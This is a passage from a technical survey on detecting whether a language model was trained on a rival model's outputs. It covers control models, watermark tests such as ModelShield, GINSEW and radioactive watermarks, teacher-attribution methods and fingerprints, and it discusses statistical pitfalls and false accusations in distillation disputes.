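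In the follow-up paper *CATER*, He, Xu and colleagues (2022) make the choice of synonym depend on the grammar of the sentence, which keeps overall word frequencies almost unchanged. Their control is a model trained on "clean" data, but they do not explain whether this means human translations or the victim's unmarked ones. The difference matters because some clean models came fairly close to a positive result. The test's p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model had no preference for the watermark. For some clean models, *CATER* reports only that the p-value was above 0.01, while Pang and colleagues treat anything below 0.05 as evidence of copying.

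He and colleagues warn that owners could use CATER to sue innocent services, and suggest that judges require a p-value below one in a million. This would protect legitimate models. However, when they varied the architecture of the imitation, they reported p-values only as below thresholds between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$, so those imitations would apparently go undetected.

A clean model also has to be trained on the same subject matter as the imitation. *CATER* includes an imitation trained on legal translations, but reports a p-value only for the imitation. One of the paper's sample watermarks replaces "responsibility" with "obligation". Lawyers use "obligation" often, so a model trained on human translations of contracts might also prefer it. Only a clean model trained on legal text would show whether this affects the test.

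Zhao, Wang and Li use controls that fit the strict definition. For each task, they trained 20 imitations on the watermarked victim's outputs and 30 other models from scratch on the original data. In their case study, the victim and the legitimate model were trained on the same public translation data, but the legitimate model's training used neither the victim's outputs nor its watermark. The watermark signal was strong in the imitation and close to zero in the legitimate model.

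The imitations differ from these controls in both the watermark and the use of the victim's outputs, so the comparison alone does not show which of the two the test detects. However, the owner's key determines how the signal varies from one input to another, and when Zhao, Wang and Li analysed an imitation with the wrong key, the signal was no longer recognisable. The victim's ordinary wording would be present whichever key they used, so the test must be responding to the watermark.

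### Four controls and what each rules out

A researcher can build four useful controls from the same backbone. If the imitation is clearly more similar to the victim than a control is, what the imitation and that control have in common cannot fully explain the similarity.

| Control | What it holds constant | Explanation it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched backbone | starting weights and pretraining text | the shared backbone | any fine-tuning for this task would have the same effect |
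| Backbone fine-tuned on human-written answers | the above, plus prompts, amount of data and training settings | the task and its subject matter | any chatbot's answers would have the same effect |
| Backbone fine-tuned on another model's answers | the above, plus training on text by a chatbot | general chatbot style | the victim's own habits, or its watermark |
| Unwatermarked control | everything except the watermark | the victim's ordinary wording | nothing but the watermark, apart from chance |

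Write $s$ for any score that measures resemblance to the victim, with $s_O$ for the untouched backbone, $s_H$ for the control trained on human answers, $s_A$ for the one trained on another model's answers, $s_U$ for the unwatermarked control and $s_I$ for the imitation. Then

$$s_I - s_O = (s_H - s_O) + (s_A - s_H) + (s_U - s_A) + (s_I - s_U)$$

Here $s_H - s_O$ is the effect of learning the task, $s_A - s_H$ is the effect of learning to write like a chatbot, $s_U - s_A$ is the effect of learning from this particular victim, and $s_I - s_U$ is the effect of the watermark. Pang and colleagues report enough to calculate $s_I - s_O$ and $s_I - s_U$. A claim of copying based on general resemblance depends on $s_U - s_A$, which they did not measure.

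If the model that supplies the answers for $s_A$ was itself trained on the victim's outputs, its answers may resemble the victim's. This makes the control look too much like a copy and makes real imitation harder to detect. Using two or three models from different developers reduces this risk, as does choosing one whose training data is public.

The unwatermarked control is also useful in tests that do not rely on a watermark, where it serves as a known imitation. If such a test cannot distinguish the control from the model trained on human answers, it is too weak to support an accusation.

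### Matching the control to the suspect

The control should start from the same backbone as the imitation, including the same version, because a developer's raw model and its finished chatbot behave differently even before any fine-tuning. An untouched backbone cannot replace a fine-tuned control, because fine-tuning can also hide what two models have in common. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from memory, but *How Much Is Left Matters* found specific recall of only 0.2% to 3.4% in two models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math backbones. Although the two measures are not identical, the difference is too large to ignore.

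The control should also use the same prompts as the imitation, otherwise a difference in subject could look like a difference in origin. The amount of data is harder to match. If the victim's answers average 300 tokens and the human ones 150, then 4,000 of each give the control only half as much text. The researcher can match either the number of answers or the number of tokens, but not both, and should ideally train one control each way. Any filtering must also be the same, so an imitation trained only on code that passed a check needs a control trained on code that passed the same check.

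Training settings include the method (full fine-tuning or LoRA), the learning rate, the cutoff length and the number of passes over the training data, which affects how strongly a watermark shows. During the test, all the models should answer the same questions, with the same opening instruction and the same rule for selecting tokens.

The researcher should train each control several times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the examples, because a single run may be unusual. If a test would flag a fraction $q$ of legitimate models, it has a probability of $(1-q)^n$ of flagging none of $n$ independent controls. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives the highest false-alarm rate compatible with no flagged controls at 95% confidence. That rate is 45% for five controls and about 10% for the 30 that Zhao, Wang and Li trained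 for each task. Even those 30 reflect only the variation in scores between training runs, because all the models for a task learned from the same data. Different companies have different data, so estimating a realistic false-alarm rate requires controls trained on several datasets.

In a real dispute, the examiner rarely knows the suspect's backbone, data or settings. The best alternative is to build a set of control models that covers the plausible choices and report the range of their scores alongside the suspect's score. If the suspect's score falls inside that range, the resemblance is not evidence of copying.

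### How the wrong control leads to a false accusation

Suppose the company with the chatbot tests the third firm's assistant, which learned from that firm's own help-desk transcripts. The company writes 1,000 customer complaints and asks each model to choose between a refund, a repair, a replacement and a referral to a member of staff. The assistant makes the same choice as the chatbot 71% of the time. The company correctly guesses the assistant's backbone, downloads it and finds that it agrees with the chatbot only 48% of the time. A gap of 23 percentage points on 1,000 questions is far too large to be luck, so the company wrongly concludes that the firm trained its assistant on the chatbot's answers.

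The conclusion is wrong because the untouched backbone has never learned to handle complaints. The gap shows that somebody taught the assistant to handle them, but it doesn't show who did. Suppose the company fine-tunes the same backbone on answers that human agents wrote to similar complaints, using five random seeds, and the five models agree with the chatbot between 68% and 73% of the time. The third firm's 71% falls within this range, so it is what one would expect from any competent help-desk assistant built on that backbone.

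Suppose the rival's assistant, which really is an imitation, scores 84%. That is above the whole range, but the company still needs a control trained on another chatbot's answers. If that control also scores around 84%, the company cannot use these questions to tell an imitation of this chatbot from an imitation of another, and it needs better ones.

### Chatbot answers in public text

A control must not have learned from the victim's outputs, which is hard to guarantee for recent backbones. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) argues that developers are likely to include other models' outputs in pretraining unintentionally, because most training text comes from the public internet, where people post chatbot answers. Even if only one token in a thousand of a 2-trillion-token pretraining set came from the victim, the backbone would have been trained on 2 billion of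 the victim's tokens. That is more than 1,600 times the 1.2 million tokens in the 4,000 answers that the attacker in the earlier example collected.

The comparison exaggerates the effect on behaviour, since fine-tuning comes last and concentrates on one kind of text. Even so, it means that almost no model with a recent backbone is certain to meet the strict definition. A workable definition is that a legitimate model has none of the victim's outputs in its fine-tuning data. If the control and the suspect share a backbone, any chatbot text in the backbone's pretraining data affects both and cannot explain a difference between them.

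A backbone older than the victim avoids the problem. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT, so the GPT-2 Large backbone in ModelShield cannot have been trained on ChatGPT's answers. But GPT-2 Large is far weaker than anything a company would sell today, so a control built on it may be of little use for judging a modern suspect.

The fine-tuning data also needs checking, because "human-written" answers may come from people who used a chatbot. If ChatGPT is the victim, answers reliably dated before its release in November 2022 are the safest choice. For newer data, the victim's owner could search for long word sequences that also occur in the victim's logged answers, much as *How Much Is Left Matters* describes for mathematics problems. This search misses reworded answers.

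### Models that name the wrong maker

Chatbots commonly name another company when asked who made them, so such an answer does not necessarily show that the model was copied. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed a developer other than their own, most often OpenAI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found confusion about identity in about 26% of 27 models.

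How often a model claims a wrong identity depends heavily on how one asks. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models with twelve prompts that hide the question in a puzzle, a picture or a story, such as a museum exhibit about the model 50 years from now. If a model avoided the question, another model asked up to three follow-up questions. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from zero to 82%, though these rates do not apply to plain questions. Most of the wrong claims named companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Krishna and Jain also found that their judge model did not consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones, and they describe their results as correlational.

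A model that claims to be another company's chatbot may have been trained on that chatbot's outputs, which sometimes mention its name. It may also have learned the name from web text containing such outputs, or it may be guessing. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* reports that Llama, Gemini and GPT made up an answer when asked who developed "PersonGPT", an invented product.

These tests are also biased if models tend to name the best-known company by default. An OpenAI model that answers "OpenAI" gets a perfect score, while a small firm's model that gives the same answer looks like a copy. The controls from the table would help detect this bias. If the untouched backbone, or a version of it fine-tuned on human answers, also names OpenAI as its developer, then the suspect's answer is not evidence of fine-tuning on OpenAI's outputs.

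Even a model that identifies itself correctly may have been trained on another model's answers. Krishna and Jain found that the rate of false identity claims fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. They suggest that the developers may have trained the newer versions more thoroughly to state their identity. Developers can do this without removing any of another model's answers from the training data.

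Li, Zhuang and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they attribute the models' confusion to hallucination (making things up) rather than copying. They found that the confused models' outputs differed statistically from those of the models they claimed to be, which is good evidence that these products were not other companies' models under a new name. This difference doesn't rule out fine-tuning on some of another model's answers, which would leave much of the backbone's own behavior intact.

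### No use, permitted use and forbidden use

Agreements determine whether a developer was allowed to use the victim's outputs, and the training records needed to settle this differ from case to case.

A developer who claims not to have used the victim's outputs has to prove a negative, so the records must be complete. They should identify the backbone and list every file in the fine-tuning data with its source, date and author, including files from outside suppliers. Bills and access logs for other companies' AI services would help confirm the list. A list compiled after an accusation is weaker evidence than one made at the time of training. The developer can make the earlier list checkable by storing a hash of each file (a short code computed from its contents) with an outside party. The best check is to let an independent examiner retrain the model from the listed files and see whether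 it behaves like the product. This also lets a firm defend itself without showing its data to a competitor.

Some uses of a victim model leave none of its text in the training data. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues used Claude's grades to help choose their training examples. If Claude were the victim, a search of the training text would not reveal this use, but the model would not be wholly independent of Claude's outputs. A strict control should avoid such uses, and the records should mention any that occur.

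A developer who had permission to train on another model's outputs does not need to hide them, but needs records that connect them to the agreement. The records must include the contract or licence, the terms in force on the day of collection, the account that made the queries and a list of the answers used in training. Permission to train a model for internal use may not cover an assistant that the firm sells. An open model's licence may also restrict the use of its outputs, as Meta's did for Llama 2, so a developer who has downloaded the weights may still lack permission to train on the outputs.

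To show that the use was forbidden, the owner needs evidence of several facts. The owner can use its logs to show that an account received the answers and accepted the terms, but the most direct evidence that the answers entered a training set is in the developer's own data files. If the terms ban training competing models, as OpenAI's do, the owner would also have to show that the new model competes with its own. A developer who took ChatGPT's answers from a public dataset such as HC3 may never have accepted OpenAI's terms, although the resulting model would still not be legitimate in the technical sense.

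## Testing whether a suspect model is an imitation

An owner who believes that a competitor copied its model can rarely see the competitor's training records, so the evidence has to come from the suspect model's outputs. Some tests check for a watermark that the owner put in the victim's outputs before the copying. Others need no preparation and check for patterns that the suspect may have learned from the victim. Watermark tests usually give stronger evidence, but even a strong result can mislead someone who doesn't know how often the test flags legitimate models.

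### How ModelShield tests a suspect

Pang and colleagues propose a test in which the victim model's owner asks the suspect model the same questions that the suspect's maker once sent to the victim. For each question, the owner checks how many of the watermark words recorded for the victim's answer appear in the suspect's answer.

For question $i$, write $WM_i$ for the recorded words, $y_i$ for the suspect's answer and $l$ for length in tokens. The answer's score is

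$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{w \in WM_i,\; w \in y_i} l(w)}{l(y_i)}$$

Each watermark word counts once, however often it appears.

Suppose the question was how to keep coffee fresh, and the recorded watermark words are "vault", "pristine" and "aromatic". The suspect answers, "Store the beans in an airtight jar, which works like a small vault and keeps them pristine for several weeks." If each word is one token and punctuation doesn't count, the answer has 20 tokens, two of which are watermark words, so it scores 0.10. Removing "small" and "several" would raise the score to 0.11.

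A legitimate model can use some of the recorded words by coincidence, especially words that appear in the question. Pang and colleagues therefore also tried counting only words absent from the question, and then only those absent words that were also rare in human answers. Scores were lower under the strictest rule, but a match on a rare word is harder to explain as coincidence.

To set a threshold score, the researchers scored eight collections of human text and averaged the top 1% of scores in each. The averages ranged from 0.0001 for financial text to 0.0995 for InstructWild, with a mean of about 0.048. They then added a margin of their choosing to the mean, which put the threshold at 0.11, above all eight averages. The margin works out at about 0.062, more than half of the threshold.

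The test uses only the suspect's $k$ highest-scoring answers, where $k$ is 1% of the answers or 100, whichever is larger. A one-sided t-test compares their average $\bar{S}$ with the threshold:

$$t = \frac{\bar{S} - 0.11}{s/\sqrt{k}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the selected scores. If the top 100 answers average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.05, $t$ is 8, a value that would be very unlikely if the true average were 0.11 or lower. Pang and colleagues conclude that the suspect is an imitation when the p-value is below 0.05. In their main experiment, with 4,000 questions, the average p-values for the imitations ranged from about $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-67}$.

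Across the 12 victims Pang and colleagues measured, watermark words made up 1.3% to 3.3% of tokens on average, so a typical marked answer scores far below 0.11 even when the victim wrote it. The test therefore relies on the top answers, the few in which watermark words are unusually dense. Many of these are probably short.

Selecting the top answers also causes statistical problems. The rule selects the best 2.5% of answers when there are 4,000 questions and the best 1% when there are 10,000, so the same model would get a higher average in the larger test. A t-test also assumes a random sample, which the highest scores are not, so its p-values are a poor guide to how often the test would flag a legitimate model.

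An owner who knows the suspect's backbone can use all the scores instead. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$KS = \sup_x \left|F_S(x) - F_C(x)\right|$$

$F_S(x)$ is the share of the suspect's answers that score $x$ or less, and $F_C(x)$ is the corresponding share for a comparison model. If 60% of the suspect's answers and 90% of the comparison model's score 0.02 or less, the statistic is at least 0.30. Pang and colleagues conclude that a suspect is an imitation if it differs significantly from both the untouched backbone and their unwatermarked control. For their own imitations, the average p-values were all below $10^{-11}$.

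### When the attacker uses few marked answers

An attacker can weaken the watermark by training on only a small share $\eta$ of the collected answers, or by mixing in other data so that the victim's answers are only a small share $\rho$ of the training set. Pang and colleagues varied each share, using Llama 2 as the backbone and questions from InstructWild. The table gives p-values for the t-test at three thresholds and for the KS comparison with the unwatermarked control.

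| Training data | t-test, 0.07 | t-test, 0.11 | t-test, 0.13 | KS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 marked answers | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ | $2 \times 10^{-13}$ | $1 \times 10^{-12}$ | $1 \times 10^{-42}$ |
| A quarter of them ($\eta = 0.25$) | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| A tenth of them ($\eta = 0.1$) | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0012 | 0.0088 | $4 \times 10^{-11}$ |
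| Half marked, half other data ($\rho = 0.5$) | 0.0059 | 0.017 | 0.027 | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| One part marked, nine parts other ($\rho = 0.1$) | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ |

Training on only 400 of the 4,000 marked answers still left a detectable trace, although the owner did not know which 400 were used and had to test all 4,000 questions. Mixing in other data weakened the trace more. With nine parts of other data, the p-value at the usual threshold was 0.031. This counts as proof of imitation under the paper's 5% rule, but it would fail a 1% rule and is far above the one in a million that He and colleagues suggested for judges.

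The rule for choosing $k$ may explain part of this weakness. The mixing experiments used 400 marked answers, and the owner tested only the matching 400 questions. If the rule stayed the same, the top 100 made up a quarter of the answers, so the average included many unremarkable ones.

Pang and colleagues also randomly inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped tokens in the marked answers before training, and detection still worked. The p-value after random insertions was about $10^{-21}$, compared with $10^{-13}$ without them. Random damage is unlikely to strengthen a watermark, so this difference probably reflects variation between training runs, and the exact size of such tiny p-values means little. None of these edits reworded a whole answer. An attacker could do that cheaply with another chatbot, and it would probably remove many more of the recorded words.

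### What a positive result proves

A p-value assumes that the suspect has no trace of the watermark, so it cannot also give the probability that this assumption is wrong. Pang and colleagues overlook this when they write that a p-value below $\alpha$ gives them "$1-\alpha$ confidence" that the suspect is a replica. That confidence also depends on how common imitations are among the suspects. If $\pi$ is the share of suspects that are imitations, $\beta$ the share of imitations that the test detects and $\alpha$ the share of legitimate models that it wrongly flags, then

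$$\Pr[\text{imitation} \mid \text{flagged}] = \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 suspects, of which 50 are imitations, and the test has $\beta = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. It flags about 47 imitations and about 47 of the 950 legitimate models, so only half of the flagged models are imitations. If half of the suspects were imitations, 95% of the flagged models would be imitations. A positive result is therefore much more trustworthy when the owner has an independent reason for suspicion, such as a rival's account with an unusual number of queries, than when the owner tests every new product on the market.

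The false-alarm rate in this calculation is an assumption, and ModelShield's true rate could be much higher. Pang and colleagues saw no false alarms in ten runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, only 16% of the flagged models in the example would be imitations.

Testing more models makes a false alarm more likely. An owner who tests 20 legitimate models, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. Anyone judging an accusation should ask how many other models the accuser tested.

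The KS test can show that two sets of scores differ, but not why. With 4,000 answers from each model, a gap of about three percentage points between the distributions is enough for a p-value below 0.05, and almost any two products with different training could differ by that much. The test also ignores the direction of the difference, so it could flag a suspect for containing too few watermark words. A long-winded suspect, for example, would tend to score lower than the control because scores are divided by length.

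A wrong guess about the backbone can also cause such a difference. Suppose the third firm in the earlier example built its assistant on Mistral, but the chatbot's owner guesses Llama 2. If Mistral gives shorter answers, the assistant's scores will differ from those of the untouched Llama 2 and any control built on it. The owner would then get two very small p-values for a legitimate model. Requiring higher scores, not just different ones, would prevent some of these errors but not this one.

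Li and colleagues avoid the need for a comparison model in their watermark for embedding services, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The victim adds a watermark only to texts whose meaning falls in certain secret regions. The owner sends the suspect model texts from inside and outside these regions, and measures how closely each result resembles the watermark the victim would have added. The KS test then compares the two groups of results. Since both groups come from the same suspect, the owner doesn't have to guess a backbone. Even without a watermark, the groups may differ because their texts cover different subjects, so the owner also needs to run the test on legitimate models.

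A chatbot's owner could choose and record watermark words for every question, but include them in the answers to only a random half of the questions. An imitation should later use the recorded words more often when answering the questions in that half. A legitimate model should show no difference between the halves beyond chance, whatever its backbone or style.

Even a test without false alarms would show only that the suspect's outputs contain the victim's mark. The suspect's maker may have trained on marked answers from a public dataset, or the product may secretly forward users' questions to the victim.

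### Synonyms and hidden waves

The lexical watermark of He and colleagues replaces common words in the victim's output with synonyms. To test a suspect, the owner divides the number of times it uses the marked synonym by the number of times it uses either word. If the victim replaces "great" with "outstanding", and the suspect uses "outstanding" 60 times and "great" 40 times, the ratio is 0.6. An attacker can defeat this test by choosing randomly between synonyms in the imitation's output.

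Zhao, Wang and Li designed GINSEW, their watermark that shifts probability between two groups of words, to survive this countermeasure. A secret key turns each input into a number $g$ between 0 and 1, and the victim changes the total probability $Q$ of one group to

$$\tilde{Q} = \frac{Q + \varepsilon\left(1 + \cos(f g)\right)}{1 + 2\varepsilon}$$

where $f$ is a secret frequency and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value they used, a group that would have had half of the probability gets between 36% and 64%, depending on the input. The owner sends the suspect many inputs, arranges the group's probabilities in order of $g$, and looks for a wave at frequency $f$. In their case study the imitation's signal was more than 20 times as strong as the noise. It was about eight times as strong in another test that used only the suspect's text.

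The researchers ranked 20 imitations and 30 legitimate models by the strength of each signal. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100 if every imitation ranks above every legitimate model and averages about 44 if the order is random. The ranges cover two translation datasets and one short-story dataset.

| Watermark | No countermeasure | Random synonyms in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 100 | 60–63 |
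| CATER | 76–83 | 63–69 |
| GINSEW | 100 | 87–93 |

GINSEW worked well as long as at least half of the training data carried the mark. It worked poorly when the imitation was a very small network, with scores falling to between 54 and 64 even without random synonyms. Studies disagree on how much it harms text quality. Zhao, Wang and Li found almost no loss in translation quality, with BLEU falling from 34.6 to 34.2. When Pang and colleagues applied it to a much larger question-answering model, the model's answers scored 0.08 on ROUGE, against 0.35 with ModelShield, and a language model rated the text very unnatural. The strength setting may explain the difference, since a stronger wave is easier to detect but distorts the text more.

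### Radioactive watermarks

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark with a more reliable test. Before the victim chooses each token, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a random part of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens, which become slightly more likely. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green each time, 10,000 tokens of unmarked text will include about 2,500 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 43. Only about two in a million unmarked texts of that length would have 2,700 or more, which is over four standard deviations above the mean.

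The advantage over ModelShield is the random key. A model that never learned from marked text should use green tokens no more often than expected by chance, whatever its writing style or backbone. The owner can therefore calculate the false-alarm rate without training any control models.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the watermark to identify text, not models. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested whether a model trained on watermarked text picks up the watermark, an effect they call radioactivity. They used Llama 2 to write 100,000 instruction-answer pairs, then fine-tuned Llama 1 on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text. They chose different base models because a shared one could have biased the result.

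The usual watermark test barely works on the imitation's output. The green tokens depend on the tokens before them, so the imitation can be biased toward a green token only after a sequence that appeared in its training data. Sander and colleagues therefore recreate such sequences and score only the tokens that follow them. Their results depend on whether the owner can see the suspect's token probabilities and whether the owner has a record of the answers that the suspect's maker collected. Each table cell gives a share of watermarked training data that was enough for detection, and the p-value at that share.

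| Access to the suspect | Owner has the collected answers | Owner does not have them |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1% marked, $p < 10^{-30}$ | 5% marked, $p < 10^{-5}$ |
| Text only | 1% marked, $p < 10^{-10}$ | 10% marked, $p < 10^{-5}$ |

The column for collected answers assumes that the attacker used all of them ($\eta = 1$ in Pang and colleagues' notation). With token probabilities and 5% marked data, the p-value stayed below $10^{-5}$ even when the attacker had trained on only one in a thousand of the recorded answers. The text-only test takes roughly 10,000 queries, which a suspicious provider might notice and block.

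A test can wrongly implicate a legitimate model if the owner's prompts contain marked text and the model repeats phrases from them, including green tokens. In the same study, Sander and colleagues found that counting such tokens gave models that had never trained on marked text an average p-value below $10^{-30}$. When they ignored every sequence that had appeared in the prompt or that they had already scored, the average was about 0.4, close to the expected 0.5. A tiny p-value is therefore convincing only if the examiner has also run the whole procedure on models known to be legitimate.

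The attacker's training method also affects the trace. Full fine-tuning gave a p-value of about $10^{-32}$, while a version of LoRA that also compresses the backbone gave $10^{-11}$. This comparison, which ModelShield does not make, suggests that an attacker who uses LoRA leaves a weaker but still obvious trace. In another test, the attacker fine-tuned the imitation again on human-written text, which raised the p-value from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, weakening the evidence but not removing it.

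Pang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about this kind of watermark. They tested Kirchenbauer's method on an imitation and got a p-value of 0.51, which is no evidence of imitation. They probably ran the usual test for marked text, which Sander and colleagues also found ineffective on models. The result also depends on how many preceding tokens determine which tokens are green. When Sander and colleagues raised that number from one to four, the p-value in a text-only test rose from about $10^{-44}$ to 0.04, because longer sequences rarely repeat in training. Both results can be right, and an owner who wants to catch imitations should choose a watermark and a test designed for that.

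*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) is a later attempt to strengthen the trace. It uses a separate model to predict which tokens would leave the most detectable trace in a student, and makes the victim favour them. In mathematics, dialogue and programming, this gave stronger detection than earlier watermarks for a similar loss of quality, even when the student's architecture was unknown.

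*Watermark Basins* (2026) tests detection on 1,200 students with 24 different architectures. With a sequence length of three and a p-value limit of 0.001, its method detected 45% of them, compared with 1.3% for the baseline. In a separate experiment with one student architecture and four teachers, it detected 96% to 100% at a limit of 0.05. An owner who insists on strong evidence would still miss more than half of the imitations in the broader test.

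### Looking for the teacher's habits

An owner who did not watermark the victim's outputs in time, or an outsider without the watermark key, has to rely on patterns that occur naturally in those outputs. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested which patterns pass from teacher to student. They trained GPT-2 on the answers of five open models (two Llamas, two models from Mistral and one Gemma) and tried to identify the teacher from the student's text.

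Comparing texts directly did not work. Across the experiments, similarity scores distinguished the teachers barely better than chance. In one test, the student's answers resembled the larger Llama's more than those of the smaller Llama, its true teacher. Measuring the probability each teacher assigns to the student's text also failed, because Gemma assigned low probabilities to summaries by its own student.

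Grammar was more informative. Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and collected the 50 most common sequences of four, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the teachers by these sequences and applied it to the students. Its accuracy in identifying the right teacher was between 51% and 71%, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on short word sequences was between 44% and 68% accurate, so the gain from grammar was moderate, and there was no gain on general instructions.

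The classifier always chooses one of the five candidate teachers, so it would have chosen one even if GPT-2 had been trained only on human text. The method can therefore help identify which model a known imitation came from, but it cannot show that a suspect is an imitation. Wadhwa and colleagues also warn that teachers with the same training data may share patterns in their output, and that a student may have several teachers.

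Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much better results by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They measure how well each version predicts a candidate teacher's answers. Write $\ell_S$ for the suspect's average loss per token on those answers, which is lower the better it predicts them, and $\ell_R$ for the earlier version's. The teacher's score is

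$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

Suppose the earlier version of the suspect had a loss of 1.3 on teacher A's answers and 0.8 on teacher B's, and the suspect now has losses of 0.9 and 0.7. A is the likelier teacher, because the suspect improved by 0.4 on A's answers and by only 0.1 on B's. The suspect's loss is still lower on B's answers because they are easy to predict.

Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students from three teachers, kept the 19 that improved on their backbones, and tested each against four candidate teachers. Using only the suspect's own loss, they never identified the right teacher when it was Qwen3 or GPT-OSS, and did so in 29% of cases when it was Llama. When they used the suspect's earlier version as a reference, they identified the right teacher for all 19. They also report near-perfect accuracy on real distilled models, including the six that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

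They use a separate procedure to decide whether any candidate was the teacher at all. The best candidate must beat the runner-up by a margin they set using models with a known history, and it must win on two different sets of questions. This safeguard is important, but the margin depends on that history being accurate. Rawat and colleagues point out that the origins of modern models are heavily entangled, so for many of them nobody outside the developer knows the true origin.

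The method also requires more access than most commercial services provide. The paper calls it black-box, but the examiner needs the probabilities that the suspect and its earlier version assign to text the examiner chooses. If the earlier version had already learned from the same teacher, the improvement would be small and the test could miss the copying. The experiments cover only students whose last stage of training used a single teacher. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has a direct interest in such tests.

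Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, train some comparison models on the teacher's written reasoning and others only on the correct answers. They measure how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning, then compare the suspect's score with those of the two groups. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and suspects based on Llama 3.2 3B, the test detected every imitation at a significance level of 0.02.

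The independent models used as controls in this small study were never trained on reasoning of any kind, so they might predict the teacher's reasoning badly because the format is new to them. A suspect trained on a different model's reasoning could then look like an imitation. A control trained the same way would show whether the test detects training on this particular teacher.

### A shared backbone is not evidence of copying

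Some methods are meant to identify a model's weights rather than its training data. Researchers often call a trait that identifies the weights a fingerprint, though Xu and colleagues use the word for a signal planted in outputs. An examiner with access to the weights can compare them directly. Without access, they can check whether the models give the same unusual answers to strange inputs, since such answers tend to survive fine-tuning. A match suggests that one model descends from the other or that both descend from the same backbone.

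Neither of these is imitation. Suppose the company in the earlier example had built its chatbot on the same published model that the rival and the third firm used. A fingerprint test would link all three products and any others built on that model, so the third firm's assistant would match even though the firm did nothing wrong. If the rival had started from a different backbone, its assistant would not match, even though the rival trained it on the chatbot's answers.

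Pang and colleagues put a watermark in the victim's weights instead of its outputs, then trained an imitation on the victim's text. They found no evidence of the watermark in the imitation (p = 0.99). If a suspect's weights closely match a closed model's, that would therefore point to a stolen file or a common ancestor.

Fingerprints still help an examiner identify the backbone from which to build the controls. They can also reveal that a firm has broken the backbone's licence, but that is a different accusation, usually for a different owner to make.

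### False claims of ownership

All these tests can fail if the accuser is dishonest. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking*, list unforgeability among the core requirements for identifying models, and want regulators or trusted third parties to verify watermarks. In ModelShield, for example, only the owner holds the record of watermark words. A dishonest owner could ask any competitor's model 4,000 questions, note a few unusual words in each answer and enter them in the record as watermark words. The test would then wrongly identify the competitor's model as an imitation.

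A secret key can be abused in a similar way. Someone who tries a million random keys on an innocent model should expect one of them to give a p-value of about one in a million. That is the level He and colleagues proposed to protect innocent services, but it protects them only if the accuser could not choose the key after testing the model.

The owner can rule out both kinds of fraud by depositing a hash of the key, or of each day's record of watermark words, with an outside party before the suspect model appears. The accused firm may also have its own copy of the victim's answers, which would show whether they ever contained the supposed watermark words.

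Tests that measure resemblance have another weakness, which is that they can't show which model copied the other. Someone who copied a model could therefore accuse the original's owner of copying. Release dates help, but developers update their models after release, and each may have trained on the other's outputs. A watermark whose key was deposited in advance does show who copied whom, because the mark can only have come from the key holder's outputs.

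Depositing the watermark key does not protect a firm against someone who deliberately spreads marked text. A hostile customer could post thousands of the victim's answers on a forum where the firm collects training data. The test would then correctly find the watermark in the firm's model, even though the firm had not intended to copy anything.

An arbitrator can also guard against an accuser who adjusts the test until it gives the desired result. Before the test, both sides would agree on the questions, the threshold and the p-value required. The arbitrator would then hide the suspect among other models that do the same job and have the same backbone, and ask the accuser to pick it out from their answers alone. With 19 legitimate models alongside the suspect, an accuser whose test does not work would pick the suspect by chance one time in 20.

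## Judging accusations against deployed models

In 2026, American AI companies and US government agencies accused at least eight Chinese developers of training models on the outputs of American ones. Their published evidence comes mostly from records of who used the American services, not from tests of the accused models.

Each accusation combines four claims: that a particular developer sent the queries, that the answers were used for training, that this training produced a particular model, and that the answers improved that model by a certain amount. These claims need different evidence. For example, a developer that collected a million answers and then deleted them would have broken the terms of service without making an imitation model.

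### The accusations and the counts

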